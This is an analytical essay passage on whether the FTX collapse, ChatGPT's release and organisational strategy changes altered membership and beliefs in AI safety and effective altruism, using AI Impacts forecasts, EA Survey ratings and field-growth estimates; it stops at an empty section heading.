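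Open Philanthropy never published the ranking, however, and one reader thought the tiers were probably accurate only to within one level, given how quickly they were made. The funding cutoff is also less sharp because funding for tier 5 was conditional, and there may be only a handful of FTX grants near the cutoff. Staff from several organisations, including Rethink Priorities, said they would be happy for others to see their own tiers.

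Rescue money could bias a study of researchers' beliefs in two ways. First, another funder concerned about AI risk may have kept the most worried researchers in the field by funding them. In a survey of only those who remained, the effect of the funder's choices would look like evaporative cooling. Following the researchers who left as well removes this bias. Second, researchers who depend on a new funder may give answers they think it would like, which following the leavers would not fix.

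### A shared scandal and too few people

The scandal affected both paid and unpaid grantees, so comparing them can measure only the effect of losing the money. Even that estimate could be biased, because paid grantees had money problems too. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX funds. 1Day Sooner, a health charity, told Bloomberg News that it had received $350,000 in August but had no immediate plans to spend it. If worries about repayment also drove some paid grantees out of the field, the comparison would underestimate how much losing a grant caused people to leave. Open Philanthropy's pause causes a similar bias in the comparison with other funders' grantees, who were also finding it harder to get their next grant.

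Another complication is that the unpaid grantees were looking for work just as ChatGPT increased interest in AI. Some may have joined companies in 2023 that would not have had a job for them a year earlier. Losing the grants would still have caused those moves, but might have sent people elsewhere at another time. The later rise in funding from Anthropic shareholders may also have brought back some people who had left.

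Even a perfectly designed study would have too few people to detect anything but a very large effect. With 40 people in each group, the 15-point difference in exits has a 95% interval of about −4 to +34 points. An 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 3 points that Tham and colleagues found would require about 1,400 people per group, several times the size of the whole AI safety field in 2022. The true effect could be much larger than 3 points, because losing a grant for good is worse than receiving it late.

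The belief estimate would be even less precise, because few grantees had recorded an estimate of AI risk before the collapse. If 15 people in each group had done so, and individual changes in those risk estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 11 points.

Lost grants could help show whether leaving the field changes people's minds, which membership surveys can't. Someone who leaves after a scandal may already have had doubts about AI risk, whereas someone who leaves because they can't pay the rent may have had none. Suppose unpaid grantees were 15 percentage points more likely to leave than paid grantees, and their average estimate of AI risk fell by 1.5 points more. Then leaving lowered the estimates of those who left because they lost their grants by an average of 1.5/0.15, or 10 points. This assumes that losing a grant affects beliefs only by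 making people leave, which would be false if it also embittered those who stayed. Dividing by 0.15 also magnifies the error, so a margin of 11 points on the difference between the groups becomes a margin of more than 70 points on the effect of leaving.

The effect on the field's average belief is easier to bound. Suppose, generously, that 40 of the roughly 400 people working on AI safety in 2022 left because they had lost FTX money, and that they had estimated the risk to be 10 percentage points higher than their colleagues did. Their departure would have lowered the average by one percentage point. Any such drop would have counteracted evaporative cooling.

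## AI researchers' forecasts before and after ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot built on a large language model. Unlike FTX's failure, ChatGPT was evidence about AI, so a researcher who changed a forecast after trying it may simply have been responding to that evidence.

OpenAI released ChatGPT with little public warning, and academic researchers' forecasts did not determine the date. The release fell between two rounds of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the answers of 738 researchers who took part between 12 June and 3 August 2022 with those of 2,778 who took part between 5 and 24 October 2023.

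### What changed between the rounds

Most respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

| Pooled forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
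|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date for outperforming humans at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023. The earlier period was less static than the dates suggest, though. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) put the time remaining at 37 years, down from 45 in 2016, because six years had gone by and the expected date had moved two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. (Small changes to the analysis later turned 2059 into the 2060 shown in the table.)

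The forecasts for full automation suggest that the answers are noisy. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, with no obvious event to explain the change, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Only 202 people answered this question in 2022. The two questions also describe almost the same achievement, yet the answers in 2023 were 69 years apart.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the probability of machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half gave the year by which it would reach certain probabilities. In 2023 the first format gave a 50% chance within 34 years and the second within 17, a bigger difference than that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both surveys used both formats, so the format can't explain the shift between them, but its effect suggests that many researchers did not hold firm views about the date.

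The shift is still too large to be chance. Among people who gave years for set probabilities, Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. In 2023, the forecast date for AI outperforming humans at every task was 12.5 years sooner, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

Forecasts for specific milestones changed much less. The pooled date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds and later for the other 11, and the average shift was one year.

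ChatGPT bears more directly on some of these tasks than on others, so forecasts for more and less exposed tasks can be roughly compared. Eleven of the 32 tasks involve ordinary language, such as translating, transcribing speech, answering factual questions or writing a bestselling novel. Their trimmed means came an average of 2.7 years sooner in 2023, compared with 1.1 years for the other 21 tasks. The bestselling novel came six years sooner, while folding laundry came less than a year sooner and assembling LEGO slightly later. Any shift due simply to the time between surveys affects both groups, so it cancels out when they are compared.

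The grouping is a judgement call, since writing songs and computer code could also count as language tasks. Including them would widen the gap slightly. A general influx of optimists would have brought forward the forecast dates for every kind of task, so the pattern is some evidence that researchers were responding to progress in language models. But an influx of people who worked on language models might also have produced this pattern.

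### How much could be composition?

In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors who had published the year before at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, it invited every author it could reach from those conferences and four other venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). The surveys were repeated cross-sections, so differences between the published averages could reflect changes in opinion, changes in who responded, or both.

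Adding venues to the 2023 survey made little difference to the forecasts. About 42% of the people who opened the survey had published only at the added venues. Their pooled forecast of when AI would outperform humans at every task differed from the others' by a quarter of a year, which would move the overall date by about 0.1 years. For full automation, the difference was 6.3 years, enough to account for about 2.6 years of the 48-year shift.

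Comparing the venues in each round doesn't show how much the pool of eligible researchers changed, because different people publish at the same conference each year. A doctoral student who first published in 2022 was eligible only for the second round, and a professor who published in 2021 but not in 2022 was eligible only for the first.

Suppose that half of the 2023 respondents were new to the field, that the rest still expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 2060, and that the people who had left held average views. For the overall average to fall to 2047, the newcomers would have to expect 2034. In the notation of the first section:

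**e (E1 − S1) = 0.5 × (2034 − 2060) = −13 years**

So newcomers would have to expect the milestone to arrive 26 years earlier than everyone else does. If they made up only a third of respondents, the gap would have to be 39 years, and their expected date would be 2021, two years before they took the survey.

Probably far fewer than half of the 2023 respondents had entered their main area of AI after the 2022 survey. The median respondent had worked in that area for five years. If those with less experience had arrived at an even rate, only about an eighth of all respondents would have entered after the 2022 survey. The true share may be higher because the field was growing, but some of the recent arrivals had only switched areas within AI.

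A much larger share may have been new to the *pool*, since experienced researchers don't publish at these venues every year. But even if 80% of respondents were new, their forecasts would have to differ from the rest by 16 years to explain the whole 13-year change. Grace and colleagues found no difference that large for any of the background characteristics they measured. Time in the field had no significant effect on the forecast, although that comparison included only 208 people. The largest difference was by region. People who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans 11 years earlier than others did, and they made up about 39% of respondents whose region was known. Even if there had been none of them in 2022, their arrival would explain only about four of the 13 years.

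Grace and colleagues fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, not a simple average of dates as this test assumes. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement calls.

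The average forecast date can differ greatly from the date when the pooled curve passes 50%. If three researchers are each certain of a different date for the milestone, 2030, 2040 and 2100, the average is 2057, but the pooled curve passes 50% in 2040. A simple average of the real answers would be useless because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. One such answer among the 1,714 in 2023 would make the average about 58,000 years later.

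However, the pooled curve is a simple average of people's probabilities in any given year, so the identity holds exactly for probabilities in a fixed year. The 2022 curve passed 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives a probability of about 33% by 2047, compared with 50% in the 2023 survey. If half of the 2023 respondents were new and nobody had changed their mind, the newcomers would have to put the chance at 67%, twice as high as everyone else. The real curve probably lies somewhat above the straight line, which would reduce the required gap, but it would still be very large for two groups of researchers who publish in the same places.

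### Who answered

ChatGPT could also have changed who was willing to take the survey. The response rate was similar in both rounds, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, but the mix of respondents could still have changed.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who responded to their 2023 survey and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Most of these traits had no significant link to forecasts.

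This result is reassuring about the 2023 round, but the check didn't cover the earlier round or the beliefs of people who didn't respond. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", which made it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. It may still have appealed to different researchers after a year of constant AI news. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents declined for reasons related to their opinions, but it doubts that the true figure is that high.

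Selective response would have to be very strong to move the pooled date by 13 years, for the same reason that newcomers would have to be very unusual. The most likely explanation for most of the shift is therefore that researchers changed their minds, although nobody has observed this directly.

### The same researchers, three years apart

The earlier study *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) tracked changes in individual researchers' forecasts. In 2019, the team contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and also surveyed a new sample of researchers. Of the 352, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from both years.

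| Year with a 50% chance of machine intelligence | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 2016, a fresh sample in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 |
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |

(The 2016 figure is 2058 here rather than 2061 because Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers differently.)

Comparisons of all respondents to each survey suggest that opinion had barely moved, but the researchers who answered both surveys had moved their forecast date 14 years later. Taken literally, these figures mean that changes of mind added 14 years to the forecast and changes in who answered subtracted 12. Similarly, matched respondents to the EA Survey follow-up had become more dissatisfied than the overall averages showed.

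But the 14-year change was not statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues analysed the two question formats separately, they found p-values of 0.03 for one and 0.86 for the other, as often happens when a result is due to chance. The two 2019 samples also answered different questions. The matched researchers got the 2016 definition, which covered every task, while the fresh sample forecast when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. Because that target is easier to reach, the fresh sample might have given a later date under the old definition.

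The two samples also differed on specific milestones. The fresh sample expected 13 of 18 tasks to be achieved earlier than researchers had in 2016. Matched researchers who gave years for set probabilities moved their dates later (p = 0.041), though the change across all matched researchers was not significant. The later dates may partly reflect a change in wording, since respondents were asked in 2016 when a task would be *feasible* and in 2019 when someone would achieve it and make it public. The fresh sample gave earlier dates for most tasks despite the same change in wording.

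A sample of 49 people is too small to show that researchers became more sceptical between 2016 and 2019, but it does illustrate that individuals can change their views even when the average stays similar. For the same reason, the typical researcher's forecast may have changed by more or less than 13 years after ChatGPT.

No one appears to have published a re-survey of the 2022 respondents. At the match rate of the 2019 study, re-contacting all 738 would have produced about 100 matched forecasts, twice as many as Zhang and colleagues had. Some people probably answered both rounds, since AI Impacts presumes that some invitees remembered an earlier survey. It emailed everyone a private link, so with respondents' permission it may still be able to match some of the answers.

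### Sooner, but not more dangerous

Estimates of catastrophic risk stayed level or fell as the timing forecasts shifted. All respondents gave a probability that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was 5% in both rounds. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

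A change in who responded is a more serious possibility here. If half of the 2023 respondents were new and nobody had changed their mind, the newcomers would have to average 4% while the rest stayed at 14%. That ten-point gap is large but conceivable, because individual estimates varied so widely.

Differences in completion could also explain much of the fall. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. Grace and colleagues received answers to this question from 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022. If the other 179 had all answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%. This extreme assumption would remove more than two thirds of the decline.

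The 2022 mean may have been unusually high. Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 7% in 2019, using a similar question. Support for more work on AI safety hardly changed after ChatGPT either. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

So a researcher can come to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more likely to end in disaster. A study of ChatGPT's effect on researchers' concern would have found a large change if it measured concern by timelines, but none if it used the median risk estimate.

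### Fifteen months of news

Even if the whole shift in timing came from researchers changing their minds, it could not all be attributed to ChatGPT. The preprint of the survey paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists several other AI systems released before the second round, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was much more capable than the model behind the original ChatGPT.

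Two open letters also drew wide attention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published a call to pause the largest AI experiments on 22 March 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, later published a short statement on extinction risk. Governments were also starting to consider regulation. (One event that Grace and colleagues cite can't have influenced the answers, because the White House issued its executive order on AI on 30 October, six days after the survey closed.)

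ChatGPT's popularity may have encouraged some of these events, in which case they are part of its indirect effect. Others, such as the release of GPT-4, would surely have happened anyway. With only one survey before ChatGPT and one after all these events, we can't tell how much of the 13-year change in the forecast was due to ChatGPT, its successors or the warnings.

Comparing researchers by specialty would help only a little. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in the longest, so one could compare language researchers with, for example, robotics researchers. But GPT-4, like ChatGPT, affected language researchers more, and the comparison would miss any change the two groups shared.

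### A tournament that ended a month too early

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides a much better baseline. Participants forecast catastrophic risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Hadshar, who co-wrote an account of the tournament with the institute, reports that the 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and their forecasts closed on 31 October, 30 days before ChatGPT's release.

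Grace and colleagues note that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The institute had recent, carefully considered estimates from identifiable people. If it had asked them again in January 2023, any change would have come after ChatGPT but before GPT-4 and the open letters. The months of debate would also have ended, making them a less likely cause of any later change.

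Every participant could use ChatGPT, so the institute would have had no unexposed group, but it could have compared answers to different questions instead. A chatbot should affect estimates of AI risk more than estimates of nuclear war, so if both rose equally, participants had probably become more pessimistic in general. This would be a difference-in-differences comparison within each person, and changes in membership could not distort it if the analysis included only people who answered twice. Dropout could still limit how widely the result applied.

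The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have re-surveyed the whole group. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the closest equivalent, a follow-up in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to find out why they disagreed. The follow-up took place after GPT-4's release and the call for a pause, and groups recruited for their opposing views can't show how the average participant had changed.

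In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released a paper checking the accuracy of old forecasts. It found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This finding shows that they had reason to update after 2022, but not whether they did.

The survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI happened to announce its o3 model during that period. Dean and Lifland could therefore compare forecasts made within a few weeks of each other, before and after the announcement. However, the 421 respondents who answered early may have differed from those who answered late, as in the EA Survey of 2022.

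### Forecasts since 2023

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The latest published forecast in the series is therefore 2047, from three years ago.

A newer survey suggests that researchers may have become more worried about the pace of development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the questions differed, and the respondents may again have been different people.

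Current forecasts vary widely depending on who makes them. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence in the spring of 2026. The definition covers 90% of non-physical work, which seems easier to achieve than every task, yet the panel's date was later than the one researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for every task.

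Specialist forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This is a clear change of mind, since the same named people made both forecasts, but it covers only a handful of forecasters who follow AI unusually closely.

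AI researchers also had good reason to revise their views. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated how fast AI would advance, though experts came closer than superforecasters.

When groups' forecasts differ widely, even a modest change in who is surveyed could look like a change of opinion. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. If a later survey replaced a tenth of those adults with Anthropic staff, the 39% figure would rise by about five points even if nobody revised a forecast.

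## AI risk as a priority in the EA Survey, and newcomers after ChatGPT

Respondents to the EA Survey rate how much priority EAs should give each of a list of causes, from 1 (no resources) to 5 (the top priority), whereas AI researchers forecast dates in their survey. The ratings compare causes, so a respondent's rating of AI risk can go up because she worries more about AI or because she thinks it now needs the money more than malaria does.

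*EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports ratings from about 3,000 people in the 2022 survey. They rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind. Ballan's summary of the 2024 ratings, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, covers about 1,850 people. Around 70% of them rated AI risk 4 or 5, and about as many did so for global health and poverty. Slightly more people gave AI risk a 5 (35% against 30%), and both causes averaged just under 4. Only AI risk and animal welfare were rated higher than in 2022.

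The rise was modest, since the two leading causes had been close in 2022 as well. Elsey and Moss calculated how often a respondent rated AI risk above global poverty, counting ties as half, and the result was near 50%. The order also depends on the question. When about 600 EAs divided up the movement's resources in a supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24, they gave 29.7% to global health and development and 23.2% to AI.

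The rise may have happened because AI progress persuaded existing members, because members who cared less about AI left after FTX, or because AI attracted newcomers. One reader of the 2022 results suggested that funding was an underlying cause, since most of the money for building the EA community goes to longtermist work and a well-funded cause attracts adherents. Funding could contribute to any of these changes by persuading members, discouraging those with other interests or paying for recruitment.

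### The share of engaged respondents

EAs who are more involved in the community tend to care more about AI. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to "neartermist" ones, such as global poverty and mental health. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. ("Highly engaged" means the top two of five levels on a scale where respondents rate their own engagement.)

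The EA Survey's average rating of AI risk can rise without anyone changing their mind if highly engaged people make up a larger share of respondents. Suppose highly engaged respondents rate AI risk at 4.2 and the rest rate it at 3.6. The average then rises as the highly engaged share grows.

| Highly engaged share | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.44 × 4.2 + 0.56 × 3.6 | 3.86 |
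| 55% | 0.55 × 4.2 + 0.45 × 3.6 | 3.93 |

The ratings here are invented, but the shares are the real ones for 2019 and 2022. When a reader asked whether changes in the mix of respondents could explain the trends, Moss agreed that they would raise support for the causes engaged members favour. He and Elsey had already plotted the ratings separately for the two groups, and support for AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security had risen in both. So the changing mix explains at most part of the earlier rise in support for AI risk.

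People can also move between the groups, which complicates this check. If someone who rates AI risk at 3.9 becomes more involved, she lowers the average of both the group she leaves (3.6) and the group she joins (4.2). Moves like hers would have hidden a rise within the two groups rather than created one.

The share of respondents who were highly engaged hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would have given longtermist causes 38.9% of EA's resources, less engaged respondents 29.7%, and all respondents together 35.0%. These averages imply that about 58% of respondents were highly engaged, since (35.0 − 29.7) / (38.9 − 29.7) ≈ 0.58. The same calculation with answers about careers gives 55%, the same as in 2022. With the invented ratings above, a rise from 55% to 58% would increase the average by less than 0.02.

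Even if the share of engaged respondents was stable, the mix of people who answered could have changed in other ways. One reader of the 2022 results objected that the engagement scale mainly reflects direct work for EA causes, so someone with an ordinary job who gives generously to global health counts as less engaged, however committed she is. Moss agreed that engagement and commitment are different. He added that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on the scale.

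### Did people with other priorities drop out?

The number of people who completed the survey fell by 42%, from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. With a drop that large, small differences in who stops answering can change the average rating. In the earlier example of a community split evenly between ratings of 4.5 and 3, the average would rise from 3.75 to 3.85 if 34% of those who gave 4.5 and 50% of those who gave 3 stopped answering.

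Other survey answers count against this explanation, though. Rethink Priorities found in December 2022 that people who favoured longtermist causes were less concerned about FTX. If people who favoured other causes had left, the remaining members should have been more longtermist overall, and ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security should have risen along with AI risk, but both fell. Agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good also fell, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

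This evidence isn't decisive. Biosecurity may have lost support because the pandemic was receding, which could hide the effect of departures. The rating of mental health also fell, as it would if its supporters had left. But the receding pandemic doesn't explain why longtermism became slightly less popular while AI risk gained support. A change in views about AI explains that more easily, since someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can prioritize it without caring about the distant future.

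Following the same people would be a much better test, and the survey team has done this for political views. The share of respondents on the left fell between 2022 and 2024, and a reader suspected that many of them had quit EA over its scandals. Most respondents log in or give an email address, so the team could link about 730 people's answers across the two surveys. It couldn't find 77% of the left-wing respondents from 2022 in the later data, compared with 73% of the centre-left ones. Among the people it could link, 27% of those on the left had moved to the centre-left, while only 2% of the centre-left had moved to the left. Much of the fall came from people describing their politics differently.

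Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for AI risk, although many of the linked respondents presumably rated it both times. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, data from 730 people would be enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.07 points.

EAs were already moving toward AI and existential risk years before ChatGPT, so some of the rise after 2022 would probably have happened anyway. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, matched the responses of 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Thirty-six had raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven had lowered it from that level, a split too lopsided to be chance. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their preferred cause since joining, and that 54% of those had moved to the long-term future and existential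 risk.

### Three windows in the 2022 survey

Comparing EA Survey results across years can't separate the effects of the two shocks of November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on the 11th and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th, so the change from 2020 to 2024 reflects both. The 2022 average isn't a clean baseline either, because many respondents answered after one or both events.

That weakens an annual average but makes the individual answers more useful. They can be split into three windows, at 9 November and at ChatGPT's release. The survey team used the 9 November split when it looked for an earlier decline in satisfaction.

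| Window | Dates | Length | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up to 8 November | About 9 days | Neither event |
| Second | 9 to 29 November | 21 days | FTX's collapse |
| Third | 30 November to 1 January | 33 days | FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release |

The simplest analysis would fit this equation to everyone's rating of AI risk:

**Rating = a + b × (after FTX) + c × (after ChatGPT) + d × (highly engaged)**

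Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, so respondents in the third window get a 1 for both events. The coefficient *b* is the change after FTX collapsed, *c* is the further change after ChatGPT appeared, and *d* is the gap between more and less engaged respondents.

The last term matters because highly engaged people tend to answer early. With the invented ratings used above, a drop of 20 percentage points in their share would lower the average by 0.12 points, which could hide a real increase due to ChatGPT. With 1,000 ratings in each window and a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between two windows would be about 0.09 points, so ignoring engagement could cause a larger error than random sampling would.

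A more flexible version would fit a separate smooth curve to the ratings by day for each level of engagement, as Rethink Priorities did for satisfaction with the community. The curves would show whether a change began at the time of the shock or was already under way.

The three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Second window | Third window | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
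| AI progress persuaded members | No change | AI risk rises, biosecurity doesn't | The same people rate AI risk higher in 2024 |
| Less concerned members left after FTX | AI risk and other longtermist causes rise | Any further rise is gradual | People who answered both surveys hardly change |
| Newcomers arrived because of AI | No change | Little or no change | People who joined from 2023 rate AI risk higher than earlier members |

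Biosecurity is a useful comparison because ChatGPT gave people little reason to change their view of it within a month. An analyst could subtract each respondent's rating of biosecurity from their rating of AI risk and see whether the gap widened in December. The subtraction would cancel out some respondents' tendency to rate every cause highly.

Moss and Sleegers gave readers of the EA Forum one link to the survey and asked people who shared it to use another, so that they could see where respondents came from. If a newsletter with many readers interested in AI had promoted the survey in December, that alone could have made the average jump. Comparing only people who arrived by the same route would reduce this problem.

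Nobody appears to have published the three-window comparison. Elsey and Moss combined the ratings from the whole period. Rethink Priorities invites requests for further analyses and has the answers and their dates, so the comparison would probably take days rather than months.

The results would cover only immediate effects. Many EAs already knew what language models could do and may have learned little from a free chatbot. GPT-4, which came out after the survey closed, may have impressed them more. Leaving a movement also takes longer than three weeks, although people can stop answering its surveys at once. News about FTX continued through December, so a change in the third window might not be due to ChatGPT. A clear jump in the priority given to AI risk, but not to other causes, at every level of engagement would be good evidence that ChatGPT changed minds. Even without a jump, more advanced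 AI systems could have changed minds later.

### Who joined EA

Newcomers could have raised the average only if there were enough of them and they rated AI risk unusually highly. If 15% of the 2024 respondents had joined since ChatGPT and rated AI risk half a point higher than everyone else, they would have raised the average by 0.075 points.

There is little sign that people who joined EA after ChatGPT cared more about AI risk than earlier members did. In the 2022 survey, recent joiners gave higher ratings to almost every cause except animal welfare, so their high ratings of AI risk are weak evidence of a particular concern about AI. In the 2024 survey, the year people joined made no substantial difference to how they would divide EA's resources, after the researchers controlled for engagement and other traits. However, the researchers tested for a steady trend across all joining years,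 so they could have missed a jump among people who joined in 2023 and 2024.

There may also have been few newcomers. The average respondent was 30.6 years old in 2022 and 32.4 in 2024, close to the two-year increase we would see if the same people had responded both times. Recent joiners have typically been about 28, so a large number of newcomers should have kept the average down, unless many young members left at the same time. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

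AI risk probably rose as a priority mainly because existing members changed their minds. The evidence for this is indirect, and it doesn't show how much of the change was due to ChatGPT, since EAs had been moving towards AI for years and many systems more capable than ChatGPT came out before the 2024 survey.

### Newcomers who went straight to AI safety

Students who became worried about AI after ChatGPT didn't have to join EA. When Leong (2024) asked organisers of student groups how they were faring in *How Well Are University Groups Doing Post-FTX?*, James Herbert replied with figures from the Netherlands. About 291 people completed the groups' introductory EA courses in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Organisers told him that students were far less interested in EA programmes but very interested in AI safety ones.

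The figures exclude people who took AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on keeping advanced AI under control. If 79 more students took that course in 2023 than in 2022, the groups taught as many people in total as in 2022. In that case, FTX and ChatGPT would have changed which course students chose but not how many came. We can't tell from the count whether the FTX scandal put students off EA or AI drew them elsewhere. Leong also said that groups in Sydney had struggled largely because fewer students came to campus after the pandemic.

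If the students most worried about AI no longer join EA, the people who do join may be less focused on AI than earlier recruits. ChatGPT could then have lowered the entry term in the EA Survey while bringing many more people into AI safety.

The workforce has certainly grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of about 40% a year. At that pace there would be roughly 1,500 in 2026, though nobody appears to have published an actual count. The estimates leave out researchers who do some safety work alongside other work on language models, and ChatGPT may have increased their number.

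The field's technical research workforce doubled, while its policy, governance and advocacy workforce grew fivefold, from 25% of the total to 45%. This shift alone could change the field's average belief. If technical researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and policy staff put it at 30%, the average would have risen from 22.5% to 24.5% with both groups' views unchanged. Policy staff could just as well give the lower estimate, in which case the average would have fallen.

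Training programmes have expanded even faster than jobs. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's workforce the year before. Some will do a second fellowship and be counted twice, and many won't find a safety job. A study that counts anyone with a fellowship as a member would therefore find far more entrants than one that counts only people with jobs.

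Application figures measure interest rather than entry, and they overstate interest because people can apply to more than one programme. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applications, so they receive at least 33 for each place. If each person applied to five programmes, there would be about seven people per place. Programmes such as MATS, which pairs trainees with research mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, would need to compare applicants' names with each other to find out how many different people want to enter the field.

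AI safety programmes could also fill the largest gap in the evidence by surveying their applicants. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI risk estimates from people who entered AI safety after ChatGPT and people already working in it. Surveying every applicant would show what newcomers believed before selection, whereas those accepted may have been chosen partly because they shared the selectors' concerns. Some applicants might exaggerate their worries to improve their chances, but an anonymous question separate from the application would reduce that temptation.

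Evidence from earlier recruits is a poor substitute for data on people who joined after ChatGPT. Hurford and Barnett found that in the 2017 survey, EAs who had joined from 2014 onwards gave AI lower priority than veterans did, which lowered the average. But newcomers' views can change quickly. In 2015 they were less keen on global poverty than veterans were, and in 2017 they were keener.

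## Changes of strategy at 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

Organisations that recruit, fund or employ people in AI safety can also alter who belongs to the field by changing strategy. If a career adviser stops covering global health, some readers will go elsewhere, and people worried about AI may take their place. If a company puts products ahead of safety research, its safety researchers may resign. These changes have dates, so researchers could compare beliefs before and after them, as they could for the collapse of FTX or the release of ChatGPT.

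However, leaders often change strategy because beliefs have already shifted. Suppose an organisation has 40 employees. In the year before its leaders decide to work only on AI, the number who consider AI the most important cause rises from 20 to 26, and in the year after the decision it rises to 28. Someone who surveyed employees only at the start and end of those two years would attribute the whole gain of eight to the decision, although six of the eight came before it and may have helped cause it. This is *reverse causation*, and it violates the condition that the outcome must not have caused the event.

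A debate over strategy may last for months, and employees who are losing it may also resign before the organization announces the result. A survey in the week before the announcement would miss them.

A series of earlier surveys would show how much had already changed before the decision. Where none exist, the best option is to study people who were affected by the decision but had no say in it, such as an adviser's readers or a foundation's grantees.

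### 80,000 Hours

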